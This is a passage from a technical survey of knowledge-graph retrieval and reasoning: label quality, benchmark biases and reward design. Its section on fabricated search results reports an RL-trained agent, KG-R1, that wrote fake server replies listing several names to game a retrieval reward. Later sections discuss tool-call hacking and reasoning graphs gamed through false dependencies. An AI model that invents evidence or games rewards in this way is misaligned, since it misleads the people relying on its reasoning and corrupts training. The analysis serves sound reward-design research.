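Part of RoG's gain in precision may come from learning which of several equivalent relations the question writer preferred, rather than from better reasoning, because the ground truth records only one choice of relations. In a question about a painting in the Russian Museum, for example, SR reached the painting through "location", while the recorded path used "collection". Cattaneo and colleagues call SR's route valid, but it doesn't match the ground truth. Hits don't have this problem, so they are a safer guide to whether the better labels helped, though they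 miss much of the change in reasoning.

SR's precision fell slightly with the better labels, and the confidence interval for that drop also excludes zero. The drop is possibly because SR learned to follow longer relation paths, which bring in more triples with each link. SubgraphRAG's precision could hardly change, because it always returned 200 triples. The average test question requires about three, so even a perfect retriever that returned 200 would have a precision of only about 1.5%. Low precision doesn't seem to matter much, since SubgraphRAG had the most hits of the three retrievers. A capable language model can ignore many irrelevant triples, but it can't use a required triple that is missing from its input.

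The differences were negligible for one-link questions and grew with the number of links. For four-link questions, the better labels raised RoG's precision more than ninefold and more than doubled the share of answers that SR retrieved. These figures come from just 50 questions, but they fit the overlap results, where shortest-path labels were almost right at one link and mostly wrong at four.

Despite their faults, shortest-path labels provide most of the benefit of ground-truth labels. Measured against GPT-5-mini's score without retrieval, they gave SubgraphRAG 93% of the improvement it got from ground-truth labels, RoG 91%, and SR 68%. This helps explain why developers who looked only at answers kept using shortest-path labels.

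Even with ground-truth labels, RoG missed 45% of the required triples and SR missed 70%, so other problems besides bad labels must contribute. One is that nearly half the test questions have a structure that never occurs in the training set. The experiment compares only fully trained retrievers, so it can't show whether valid paths became more common early in training and then rarer, as the optimisation account predicts.

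### Human-written questions and incomplete graphs

A language model wrote GTSQA's questions, and people may ask different ones. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore used Mintaka, a set of human-curated questions, to test retrievers trained on GTSQA. GPT-5-mini alone answered 79.12% of the Mintaka questions. With SubgraphRAG trained on GTSQA, it answered 85.81%, almost the same as with SubgraphRAG trained on Mintaka (86.12%). RoG added less than a percentage point whichever dataset it was trained on. So what SubgraphRAG learns from GTSQA carries over to human-curated questions. The test didn't include retrievers trained on shortest paths, however, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of better labels carries over too.

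The average effect depends on the mix of questions. Cattaneo's group deliberately made the test set hard, and about two thirds of its questions need chains of two or more links, compared with about a third in WebQSP. A developer whose users mostly ask one-link questions should expect a smaller benefit.

In GTSQA, the graph also always contains every required triple. The retrievers search a reduced graph of up to about 30,000 links for each question, and the researchers put back any required triple that the reduction had removed. Real graphs may lack required triples, so the experiments don't test questions where a retriever could find only a spurious path and should ideally return nothing.

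Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG*, report related results for older questions about Freebase. To get better labels than shortest paths, they had a language model choose sound chains of reasoning from a pool that contained the shortest paths and the direct links of the question's entities and the answers. They then trained a retriever on the chosen triples and measured F1, which combines the precision and recall of the final answers:

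| Labels | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 76.6 | 57.6 |
| Triples chosen by GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 60.6 |
| Triples chosen by a small Llama model | 78.0 | 60.1 |

The gain was larger on ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions need up to four links, than on the simpler WebQSP. Two other kinds of retriever gained more than 5 points on a version of ComplexWebQuestions that excludes questions whose answers are missing from the graph. On questions from unseen domains in another dataset, a retriever trained on a fifth of the ComplexWebQuestions training set scored 75.2 with the better labels and 71.1 without them. But Zou and colleagues had no ground truth, so they could not show that the chosen triples are the right ones, only that they lead to better answers.

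Training on shortest paths may hurt accuracy even on simple questions. When *Reward on Path* replaced RoG's shortest-path labels with paths chosen by a learned score, F1 rose by 5.4 points on WebQSP, which has the simpler questions, and by 4.1 on ComplexWebQuestions. This could be because a wrong path can be as short as the right one. In a question about a birthplace, for example, "place of death" also leads to the answer if the person was born and died in the same place.

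### What people think of the paths

GTSQA tests retrievers that learn from shortest paths. Older evidence covers programs rewarded for reaching the answer, whatever the length of the path. In 2021, Lv and colleagues used their ratings of path patterns, discussed earlier, to score nine systems that predict missing facts. They reported that over 60% of the paths they had labelled by hand were unreasonable.

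Rating every possible path was impractical. Their graph, a Wikidata extract of about 16,000 entities, had some 16 million paths of up to three links that connected the two ends of a test fact. Ignoring the entities in between reduced these to 96,019 patterns. Annotators rated 102,694 example paths for the 15,458 most promising patterns, and the remaining patterns got the average score of a small sample. The researchers then took each system's preferred path to the correct answer and looked up its score:

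| System | Correct answer ranked first | Average path score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 37.5% | 28.1 |
| MultiHop, best version | 41.8% | 30.6 |
| RuleGuider, weakest version | 13.8% | 33.3 |
| RuleGuider, best version | 38.8% | 34.3 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9% | 38.4 |

MultiHop is the program by Lin, Socher and Xiong. RuleGuider builds on it by also rewarding paths that match mined rules, and AnyBURL applies mined rules directly. Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. The best version of MultiHop was three times as likely as the weakest version of RuleGuider to rank the correct answer first, but people judged MultiHop's paths to be slightly worse.

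Choosing the highest-scoring path for every fact would have given an average of only 63.4, so for many facts the graph contained no fully reasonable path of three links or fewer. Lv and colleagues mention that "cause of death" is hard to infer by any reasonable path. A program rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by abstaining in such cases, so it will learn any path that works. The programs' scores of around 30 are low partly because the graph lacked reasonable paths, but the gap between those scores and 63.4 shows that the programs often used a path when a better one was available.

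### When the test itself rewards closeness

Distance can also distort a benchmark, so that a method scores well without using relations at all. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024) reports this problem in tests where a program learns on one graph and then predicts missing facts in another, which contains new entities and sometimes new relations. These tests are meant to show whether a program has learned general patterns instead of memorising particular entities.

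They tried a method that learns nothing, Personalized PageRank. It imagines a walker who starts at the entity in the query, follows links at random, and jumps back to the start with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The score of every other entity is the probability of finding the walker there:

$$\text{pr}_s = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k\, W^k x_s,$$

where $x_s$ puts the walker at the start and $W$ moves it along one random link. Because of the factor $(1-\alpha)^k$, short walks count for more. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a two-link walk has a weight of 0.72 and a five-link walk 0.44. The formula ignores the names of relations, so it ranks candidates for "place of birth" and "employer" identically.

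As expected, this method did badly on the original FB15k-237, placing the correct entity in its top ten for just 2.7% of queries. But it averaged 42.7% on four of the test sets that researchers had cut from that graph. Across all the inductive test sets, it scored only 25% to 29% below the best trained systems.

The cause was the way researchers had built the tests. They sampled the neighbourhoods of random entities to form a training graph, removed it, and sampled the test graph from what remained. Removing links lengthens many shortest paths, but entities that stand in a true relation usually stay close because they have more short connections than unrelated pairs do. In the resulting test sets, the correct answer tends to be much closer to the query entity than the wrong answers. Across 25 datasets, this gap had a correlation of 0.87 with PageRank's score.

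To reduce the effect, Shomer and colleagues divided each original graph into densely connected parts with few links between them, and used separate parts for training and testing. This cuts fewer of the connections within each part. The table gives PageRank's top-ten score, with the average distance gap in brackets:

| Source graph | Original | Older test sets | Rebuilt test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
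| WN18RR, from WordNet | 46.2% (4.1) | 66.0% (6.3) | 45.1% (3.2) |
| CoDEx-M, from Wikidata | 9.0% (0.2) | 21.1% (0.8) | 11.2% (0.2) |
| FB15k-237, from Freebase | 2.7% (0.5) | 21.4% (2.4) | 10.8% (0.5) |

The rebuilt test sets are clearly better, but they inherit any bias in the original graph. On one of the two rebuilt WordNet graphs, PageRank still scored 66.2%, while NBFNet, the best of the trained systems, scored 75.5%.

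It is less clear how much the trained systems had relied on distance. NBFNet's average score on WordNet fell from 72.2% to 52.5% on the rebuilt tests, as expected if distance had been helping it. On Freebase, PageRank's score halved but NBFNet's rose slightly, from 24.8% to 26.9%, so there NBFNet had probably learned something else. The old and new graphs also differ in other ways, and these comparisons can't separate those differences from the effect of distance. At the least, a high score on the older tests was weak evidence that a system had learned what relations mean.

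### Conclusions that no single path supports

Better labels and tests still rest on the assumption that the reason for a conclusion is a path, or several paths that meet at the answer. This is true by design in GTSQA, where every required triple lies on a path from an entity in the question to the answer. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoRA, a benchmark for cases where the reason does not take this form.

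Suppose we want to know whether Mary lives in Rome, given that John is her child, he lives in Rome, and Eve is his schoolmate. The path from Mary to John to Rome isn't enough to tell, because John could be an adult who has moved away. In NoRA's simplified world, however, everyone with a schoolmate is underage, and underage children live with their parents, so Mary must live in Rome. This proof depends on John's link to Eve, which lies on no path between Mary and Rome. Training a retriever on paths between the two, whether shortest or hand-picked, would not teach it to fetch that link.

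Das and colleagues measure this difficulty by counting the links in a proof that are on no path between the two entities. Training problems had at most two such links, and a harder group of test problems had three or more. To solve a problem, a system had to name every relation between two entities. The best systems solved 90% of new problems that resembled the training set, but no system solved more than 6% of the harder group. NBFNet, which did well in Shomer's tests, solved 58% of the problems that resembled the training set and 1% of the harder group. In a version of the benchmark without ambiguous facts, the best result on the harder group was 11%.

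These systems had to work out the rules of NoRA's world from examples, which is hard in itself, so Das and colleagues also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and gave it all the rules. It was almost perfect when every link in the proof lay on a path between the two entities. With three links off the path, its accuracy dropped steeply, and it solved none of the problems that needed seven steps of inference. Newer models may well do better, but a language model can only use the link to Eve if the retriever passes it on.

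## When the system can write its own links

A retriever can miss the link to Eve but can't invent it, whereas a system that writes its own evidence could. That makes causal Goodhart possible, because inventing evidence can raise the reward without making the conclusion better supported. A reward for closeness can't discourage this, since adding a link never lengthens a shortest path.

### Fabricated search results

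*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* introduced KG-R1 in September 2025. KG-R1 is a small language model that answers questions by querying a graph over up to five turns. It can request from a server the relations into or out of an entity, or the entities at the other end of a relation. The server's reply appears in the conversation as a marked block of text, which the model reads before it writes its next query.

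At the end of each attempt, the model earns

$$R = \text{answer score} + v_{\text{ret}},$$

where $v_{\text{ret}}$ is 1 if any correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved information, and 0 otherwise. Each turn can also earn smaller rewards, for example for a query that returns something from the graph.

The developers normally train KG-R1 with a method called GRPO, in which the model tries each question 16 times and training compares each attempt with the average. They also tried PPO, an older method in which a second model, the critic, predicts how much reward to expect. Under PPO, the agent began to write the server's replies itself. Asked who directed *Inception*, it wrote a normal query and then a fake result listing Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its final answer named Nolan as the director and the other four as co-directors.

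Listing several names raises the expected reward because $v_{\text{ret}}$ requires one correct name and doesn't penalise wrong ones. Suppose the agent's best guess is right 30% of the time, and its five best guesses include the right answer 60% of the time. If it puts only its best guess in the fake result and repeats it as the answer, it earns 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 on average. If it puts all five in the fake result and answers with the best one, it earns 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. An honest search earns 2 when it succeeds, and when it fails the agent can still guess and earn 0.3 on average. With these invented numbers, honest searching earns more only if it succeeds more than about 35% of the time. A model at the start of training may well do worse than that on hard questions.

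This calculation assumes that the scoring program counted the fake blocks as retrieved information. The developers imply this when they write that the agent fabricated content to earn reward, though they also note that the critic couldn't distinguish fake results from real ones. Fooling the critic would probably not be enough, because the critic only predicts rewards, and its predictions would fall if fake results never earned any.

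The developers blame PPO for a large drop in accuracy, but their PPO run also left out the rewards for individual turns. Their other experiments help to separate the two changes:

| Training method | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all rewards | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, no reward for retrieving the answer | 78.7% | 62.6% |
| GRPO, no turn rewards | 69.3% | 52.0% |
| PPO, no turn rewards | 59.6% | 35.7% |

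Removing the turn rewards lowers scores by about 13 points on both sets of questions, and switching to PPO lowers them by another 10 on WebQSP and 16 on ComplexWebQuestions. So PPO accounts for roughly half of the total drop. It is unclear how much of that half comes from fabrication, because the developers give examples of it but don't report how often it occurs.

Their solution was to keep GRPO and the turn rewards. The server also returns an error message when a query names an entity or relation that the graph lacks. But a fake result can still earn reward, since the GRPO version uses the same $v_{\text{ret}}$. A more direct fix would be to calculate $v_{\text{ret}}$ only from text that the server sent, which the training program can identify because it inserted that text itself. Another would be to drop $v_{\text{ret}}$, which would lower performance by 3 or 4 points.

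An agent can also make real queries and ignore the results. Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer from what they learned in training. The final version of KG-R1 seems to do this sometimes. On ComplexWebQuestions, it answered 65.3% correctly but retrieved a correct answer for only 52.1%, so for at least 13% of the questions it was right without having found the answer in the graph.

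*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls such failures "tool-call hacking". One reward in *KG-Hopper* (2026), another question-answering system, looks vulnerable to it because it rewards the model for every call to the query tool. This is meant to stop the model from relying on memory, but the model can call the tool and still answer from memory. A language model also scores the reasoning, which may limit this. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* uses a safer design, which rewards overlap between the model's reasoning and a recorded path in the graph. The model earns this reward only if its answer is correct, and it has no control over the recorded path.

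### Building a graph from text

In October 2025, a month after KG-R1, Tsang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result with a system that had far more freedom to invent links. In *AutoGraph-R1*, they trained a language model to write an entire knowledge graph from passages of text and rewarded it for how useful the graph was. The facts in the graph became more accurate.

The reward depends on what the graph is for. If it is the source of facts, a retriever collects the triples within three links of the entities in the question. A second language model then sees the question, the true answer and those triples, and judges whether the answer can be deduced from them. A "yes" earns 1 and a "no" earns 0. If the graph is instead an index for finding passages, the reward is the share of the required passages that the retriever finds:

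$$R_I = \frac{|\text{retrieved passages} \cap \text{required passages}|}{|\text{required passages}|}.$$

During training, the retriever returns as many passages as the question requires. If a question requires two passages and only one of them is in the top two, the reward is 0.5.

Both rewards led to better answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average F1 of the final answers rose by 1.4 to 3.0 points, depending on the retriever. Tsang and colleagues also compared the triples with the source text, to see whether the graphs had become more useful at the expense of accuracy. These are the results for passages from 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each need several facts:

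| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None | 83.5 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| | Deducibility reward | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| | Passage reward | 96.2 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 94.8 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| | Deducibility reward | 95.5 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| | Passage reward | 98.4 | 94.5 | 96.2 |

The smaller model's gain here was the largest in the study, and on the other three sets of passages the deducibility reward raised its F1 by 3 to 9 points. The larger model had less room to improve. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, the reward lowered the larger model's precision from 98.5 to 97.5 but raised its recall by 3 points. One would expect this trade-off from a reward that gives credit for necessary facts but doesn't directly penalise false ones.

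A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the factual quality. To test coverage, it wrote multiple-choice questions about each passage and answered them from the triples. It may have been able to answer some without the triples, since much of the text comes from Wikipedia. That would inflate the scores of trained and untrained models alike, so it can't easily explain the improvement. But the judge could also miss the same things as the models that wrote the triples, and Tsang's group reports no human check.

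### Why the graph builder did not cheat

The most important protection is probably that the graph builder is never given the question. Its instructions contain only a passage and a request to extract all the relevant facts. If the passage is about Gregory's family, the question could be about his grandchild, his sons or his place of birth. The builder can't invent a link to answer a question it hasn't been given, so its best strategy is to record what the passage contains. KG-R1, by contrast, has the question in its input when it writes a fake result, so it can fill the result with plausible answers.

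The deducibility reward also depends on what the triples mean. The judge is told to say "yes" only if the triples fully support the answer without outside knowledge. A judge that follows this instruction would reject the link from Gregory to "saint" as evidence about his grandchild, whereas KG-R1's $v_{\text{ret}}$ would accept it because the word "saint" appears. But the judge doesn't always follow the instruction, and it may accept weak evidence because it already has the true answer. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one raised average results by about 1 point, so the judge's quality matters somewhat.

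The passage reward has a different safeguard, which is that the builder can't change which passages the question requires. Linking everything to everything would also backfire. The retriever ranks passages by following links outward from relevant triples, so if everything were linked, the required passages would no longer stand out.

The trained builders didn't pad their graphs. On HotpotQA, the larger model wrote 8.3 triples per document after training with the deducibility reward, down from 8.8. It also used a third more distinct relation names, which suggests that its facts were more specific. In one published example, the question is which of two film directors died first. The untrained model recorded that one died in Baden-Baden and that the other was American, while the trained model recorded both dates of death.

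However, neither reward compares the triples with the passage or penalizes false triples that no question involves. A builder could earn the reward by adding a true fact from memory or by inventing a fact that happened to support the answer. Tsang and colleagues also didn't remove the protections one at a time, for example by showing the builder the question, so it is uncertain which ones mattered.

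Tsang's group did find one problem during training, when Llama models often repeated the same triples until they ran out of space. The group added a penalty for repetition and gave no reward if more than 30% of the triples were repeats. The repetition looks more like a malfunction than an exploit, because a repeated triple adds no information that could earn a higher reward.

Tsang and colleagues also tried the more obvious reward, which is the F1 score of the final answer. The table shows the average F1 for each retriever with the larger model:

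| Retriever | No training | Final-answer reward | Deducibility or passage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood of the question's entities | 34.9 | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| Most similar triples | 38.0 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | 38.3 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| HippoRAG (passages) | 47.5 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 (passages) | 48.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 |

The final-answer reward lowered the average for three retrievers, left one unchanged and raised it for one. The reward itself fluctuated during training without a clear upward trend. The builder had therefore not learned to game this proxy, so this was not a case of Goodhart's law. Tsang's group attributes the fluctuation to noise, because small differences in wording can change an answer's F1 score. Another likely source of noise is that the model that writes the answers may use its own knowledge when the graph falls short. It can then answer correctly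 despite a bad graph, and the builder is rewarded for links that played no part in the answer.

### Useful links with the wrong meaning

AutoGraph-R1 improved both usefulness and accuracy, but an older experiment shows that a graph can have one without the other. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained programs to answer commonsense questions using ConceptNet. They then froze the programs and changed the relations in the graph. In one version, they gave each link its least plausible relation. In another, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chose among implausible relations and was rewarded for how well the frozen program still answered questions.

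A separate program scored how plausible the links were, from 0 to 1. The table gives one question-answering program's accuracy on two sets of questions, with the average plausibility in brackets:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 56.9% (0.94) | 66.8% (0.93) |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4% (0.33) | 66.8% (0.27) |
| Relations chosen by the policy | 55.2% (0.32) | 67.3% (0.26) |
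| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% (0.93) | 66.8% (0.92) |

The OpenBookQA result is striking but is weak evidence about the policy, because the program did just as well when Raman's group had deleted almost the whole graph. It apparently made little use of the links when answering. The CommonsenseQA result is more informative. Using the least plausible relations eliminated the benefit of having a graph, while the policy's equally implausible choices preserved about half of it. The policy had found relations that meant the wrong thing to people but still helped the program.

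For example, one question is about someone who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The original graph links "print" to "handwritten" as its antonym, which helps explain the answer. The policy changed the relation to "not desires", which makes no sense. Every change the policy made affected only the relation between two linked entities, so all graph distances stayed the same. A score based on path length would therefore not distinguish the damaged graph from the original.

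People also rated the paths that a second program relied on for questions it answered correctly. On OpenBookQA, average readability fell from 0.36 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CommonsenseQA it hardly changed, and the raters agreed with one another only slightly. Even with the original graph, the paths had low relevance to the question, at about 0.1, so they were already poor explanations.

Raman and colleagues set out to damage the graph's meaning and let the policy choose only from implausible relations. Their experiment therefore shows that a useful graph can be nonsense, but not that training for usefulness normally produces nonsense. They also mention that some of the original relations were wrong and that the changes occasionally corrected them. AutoGraph-R1 probably has some protection against nonsense because a language model reads its triples as words. Raman's programs converted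 each relation into numbers, which could improve their results whatever the relation's name meant.

### Reasoning graphs that a model writes for itself

The graph-writing method of Liu and colleagues, from January 2026, lets a model directly control connections that earn rewards, because the model itself lists the "parents" of each step, the earlier steps it depends on. The five rewards are based on whether the graph is connected, whether it has a route to the answer, what share of the text lies on some route from the start to the answer, what share of the steps lead to the answer, and whether the format is correct. All five depend only on the structure, because Liu's group wanted to avoid spending resources on judging what the steps mean.

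A single false dependency can raise these scores. Suppose a solution has ten steps of equal length, and four of them form a dead end. An accurate graph scores 0.6 on both shares. If the model lists the last step of the dead end as a parent of a later, useful step, all ten steps lie on a route to the answer and both scores become 1. With equal weights on the five rewards, the total rises by 0.16. The format rules allow this if the model labels the later step as one that combines several earlier steps.

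Liu and colleagues use two safeguards besides the format rules. Before reinforcement learning, they train the model on example graphs in which a language model has checked that each step fits with its parents. This should teach the model to write genuine links, but nothing repeats the check during reinforcement learning. The second safeguard ties graph rewards to correct answers. If half of the attempts at a problem are correct, each correct attempt starts with a score of +0.5 and each wrong one with −0.5. A correct attempt's score can rise if its graph is better than those of the other correct attempts, and a wrong attempt's score can fall if its graph is worse than those of the other wrong attempts.

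Without this second safeguard, the larger model scored 32.5% on AIME 2024, below both its 43.8% with ordinary GRPO and its 40.0% before reinforcement learning. This result would be expected if the model had sacrificed correct answers for better-looking graphs. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40.0% amounts to about two problems per attempt at the exam. On two easier sets of problems, accuracy still rose 1 to 3 points above its level before reinforcement learning. Liu's group reports accuracy for this comparison but not the graph scores, which would show whether the model was gaming them.

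With the safeguard, the structural rewards seem useful. Removing the rewards for connectedness and for the share of useful text made the AIME solutions about three times as long and lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 43.3%. However, a correct solution can still earn a bonus for a false dependency. The safeguard protects the answer but not the graph, so the graph could still mislead someone who reads it to find out why the answer is right.

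## Restricting which links and paths may count

A developer can limit which connections a system may use, or penalize suspicious ones, instead of relying on a reward to produce genuine connections. Ciampaglia and colleagues, for example, penalized paths that pass through hubs.

### Penalties for hubs and common relations

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UniRel*, include a similar penalty in a reward for training language models. Each question is about how entities are related, for example Meghan Markle and Queen Elizabeth II, and the answer is a small piece of the graph that joins them. One two-link path goes through "female", and another goes through Prince Harry, who is Markle's husband and the Queen's grandson. The paths are the same length, but "female" has far more links than Prince Harry.

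The reward uses two quantities. The hub penalty of an entity $e$ is $\log(1 + \deg(e))$, where $\deg(e)$ is its number of links. The rarity of a relation $r$ is $\log(|\mathcal{T}|/n_r)$, where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of triples in the graph and $n_r$ is the number that use $r$. Dividing each quantity by its largest value in the graph gives $h(e)$ and $i(r)$, which run from 0 to 1. An answer $a$ then earns

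$$R(a) = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{connected}} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_{e \in a} h(e)}{7} + \frac{\sum_{r \in a} \left(1 - i(r)\right)}{6}\right).$$

For a question about two entities, a connected answer in the right format scores between 0 and 1, a disconnected one scores −1, and a badly formatted one scores −3. Before the model answers, a retriever deletes hubs from the part of the graph the model will see. It never deletes the entities in the question, and it relaxes its threshold if the deletions disconnect those entities.

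This reward discourages paths through "female", but its hub penalty can't discourage a false direct link. The two entities in the question appear in every connected answer, so their penalties don't affect the ranking, and a direct link has no other entities. Only its relation can be penalised, by at most $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.083$. A true two-link path through an obscure entity with $h = 0.3$, using two relations with $i = 0.5$ each, has a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(0.3/7 + 1/6) \approx 0.105$, so the false link scores higher even if it uses the most common relation in the graph.

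Irrelevant links also get through if they are rare. One question is how the 2003 NFL Draft and the actor Philip Baker Hall are related. The smallest answer runs through the United States. The trained model goes from the draft to Marshall University, then to the fraternity Alpha Sigma Phi, then to the University of Toledo, where Hall studied. This path avoids the hub, but the connection is still a coincidence, though a more obscure one. The model did better with football and the Sapienza University of Rome, connecting them through the football club A.S. Roma and the city of Rome. Tang and colleagues drew the pairs at random from entities at most four links apart, so some pairs probably have no meaningful connection. The reward doesn't encourage the model to report this, because any connected answer scores higher than a disconnected one.

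Training raised the average reward in every test, but mostly for reasons other than avoiding hubs. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters on DBpedia500, the largest of the seven graphs:

| | Before training | After training | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −1.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Entity penalty, connected answers | 3.00 | 5.19 | 1.92 |
| Relation penalty, connected answers | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.58 |

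Training raised the share of answers that connected the two entities from 6.8% to 82.8%. Putting the penalties into the formula gives connected answers an average score of 0.38 after training, down from 0.54 before. This comparison is a little unfair because the untrained model probably connected only the easiest pairs. Still, the trained model's entity penalty was 2.7 times the best possible, so it had learned to connect entities much better than it had learned to avoid hubs.

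Tang's group did not train a model without the hub term or one without the relation term, so each term's contribution is unknown. The closest evidence comes from varying the two divisors, since larger divisors weaken the penalties. When the divisors rose from 5 and 4 to 8 and 7, a smaller model connected 64.2% of pairs instead of 59.0%, but the entity penalty of its connected answers rose by 36% and the relation penalty by 25%. The penalties therefore seem to work as intended, but they also reduce the number of pairs the model connects.

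Another experiment replaced every name in the test graphs with a meaningless code. Most models did worse, some much worse. But on a graph about films, a small Llama model connected 67.2% of pairs when given codes and 64.2% when given names, and its reward was also slightly higher with codes. A model can do equally well without knowing what any relation means, because the reward formula contains only counts.

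### Type constraints

A type constraint restricts the kinds of things a link can join. It comes from an ontology, a formal description of the classes in a graph and the relations between them. An ontology might specify that "has leader" runs from a political body to a person. A program that enforces this will reject a "has leader" link from Canada to Ottawa, but it will accept a false one from Canada to Joe Biden because he is a person.

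The share of false links that a type check catches depends on how the errors arise. Suppose 5% of the entities in a graph are towns or cities. If an error replaces someone's birthplace with a random entity, the check will catch it 95% of the time. But a program that extracts facts from text is more likely to pick another town from the same paragraph, and the check will accept every error of that kind.

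Type checks can apply to answers as well as links. Asked who plays Ken Barlow in *Coronation Street*, one system answered "Ken Barlow". Requiring the answer to be an actor would rule that out, although it wouldn't supply the correct name, William Roache. The check doesn't help with the Gregory question, because "saint" is a canonization status no matter who holds it.

Strict checks also reject true links when the graph doesn't record an entity's type. RDF Schema, a web standard for describing classes and relations, avoids this by using the constraint to infer the missing type. But a program following the standard would conclude from the false link that Ottawa is a person. To detect the error, it would also need a statement that nothing is both a city and a person.

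### Rules for sequences of relations

Since a well-typed link can still be irrelevant, some systems restrict the whole sequence of relations to patterns that experts have written or that a program has mined from the graph. RuleGuider (2020), whose paths people rated only slightly above MultiHop's, rewards matches with mined rules. RARL (2021) uses mined rules to supervise the policy's choices. The strictest option is to let nothing count except the rules, which is how Jiang and colleagues used AMIE+. Their tests give the share of queries with the correct answer ranked first, followed here by a score for reasonable paths (100 minus the average Path Spuriousness in percent):

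| Graph | MultiHop, no rules | RARL, guided by rules | AMIE+, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 90.5%, 65.3 | 76.2%, 64.5 | 53.4%, 92.1 |
| Kinship | 78.8%, 48.4 | 61.3%, 49.6 | 58.2%, 76.7 |
| FB15k-237 | 32.7%, 50.6 | 28.4%, 54.4 | 13.8%, 68.8 |
| WN18RR | 41.2%, 73.9 | 40.0%, 74.0 | 34.8%, 99.2 |
| NELL-995 | 65.0%, 79.1 | 62.8%, 81.4 | 51.2%, 95.1 |

Guiding RARL with rules made little difference to its paths, which scored at most 3.8 points above MultiHop's and slightly below them on UMLS. RARL was also less accurate than MultiHop on all five graphs, but the rules may not be the cause, because MultiHop, unlike RARL, receives a partial reward for plausible answers that are missing from the graph.

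AMIE+'s paths were more reasonable, but they covered fewer queries. On NELL-995, it ranked the correct answer first for 51.2% of queries and in the top ten for 51.5%, compared with 65.0% and 82.9% for MultiHop. When AMIE+ didn't rank the correct answer first, it almost never had it in the top ten either, presumably because no rule led to it. Its high path scores probably also exclude those queries, since they have no path to score.

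Mined rules can also reflect patterns in the graph that have nothing to do with the question, like the path that predicted "natural causes" from the cities where people died. If most canonization statuses in a graph are "saint", the rule "if someone is a saint, so is their grandchild" will usually hold for grandchildren with a recorded status. A program that accepts rules because they usually hold would approve the direct link from Gregory to "saint".

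An expert would reject that rule, but expert judgement is expensive. Lv and colleagues could not have every pattern rated, even for their fairly small graph.

### Writing only paths that exist

A language model that writes out its reasoning can follow an approved sequence of relations and still invent the facts. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents GCR, a system that prevents this. Some of its developers also worked on RoG.

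GCR first collects every path of up to two links from the entities in the question. It stores them as text in a trie, a tree in which paths that begin with the same words share a branch. A language model then writes a path one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a path $w$ for question $q$ is

$$\prod_{i} P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\; C(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

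where $P$ is the model's usual probability for the next token. $C$ is 1 if the text up to and including $w_i$ is the beginning of a stored path, and 0 otherwise. After finishing the path, the model writes a tentative answer without this restriction. GCR produces ten such paths and answers, and a more capable language model uses them to write the final answer.

In one example, the question is where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, the model generated a statement that his place of birth was Tampa, but still gave the correct answer, "Mobile, Alabama". A type check would have accepted Tampa because it is a city. GCR can't generate that link because it isn't in the graph, and the path it does generate leads to Mobile.

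Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it exists in the graph, so GCR's paths are 100% faithful by design. When they removed the constraint, the share of correct answers on ComplexWebQuestions that came with a faithful path fell to 48.1%, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On WebQSP, both shares fell.

A path can be faithful in this sense but irrelevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed real links from Bligh to a government position and then to its jurisdiction, and answered "Queensland". The correct answer is the electoral district of South Brisbane.

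Another path reached the right answer on weak grounds. To find Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR went from Ferguson to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Luo's group presents this as a success, but the same two relations could also lead to Ferguson's former wife, through his children from an earlier marriage. A language model rated the logical coherence of GCR's paths at an average of 3.9 out of 5, where 4 means "mostly coherent with minor assumptions or weak steps".

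Filtering out irrelevant paths by their entities is unreliable because many valid paths in Freebase contain entities without a descriptive name. The path from Bligh to Queensland, for example, runs through an entity whose only name is "m.0cr320w". Liu, Zhou and Wang warn in *Chain-of-Relations* that systems which choose paths by their intermediate entities discard valid ones for this reason.

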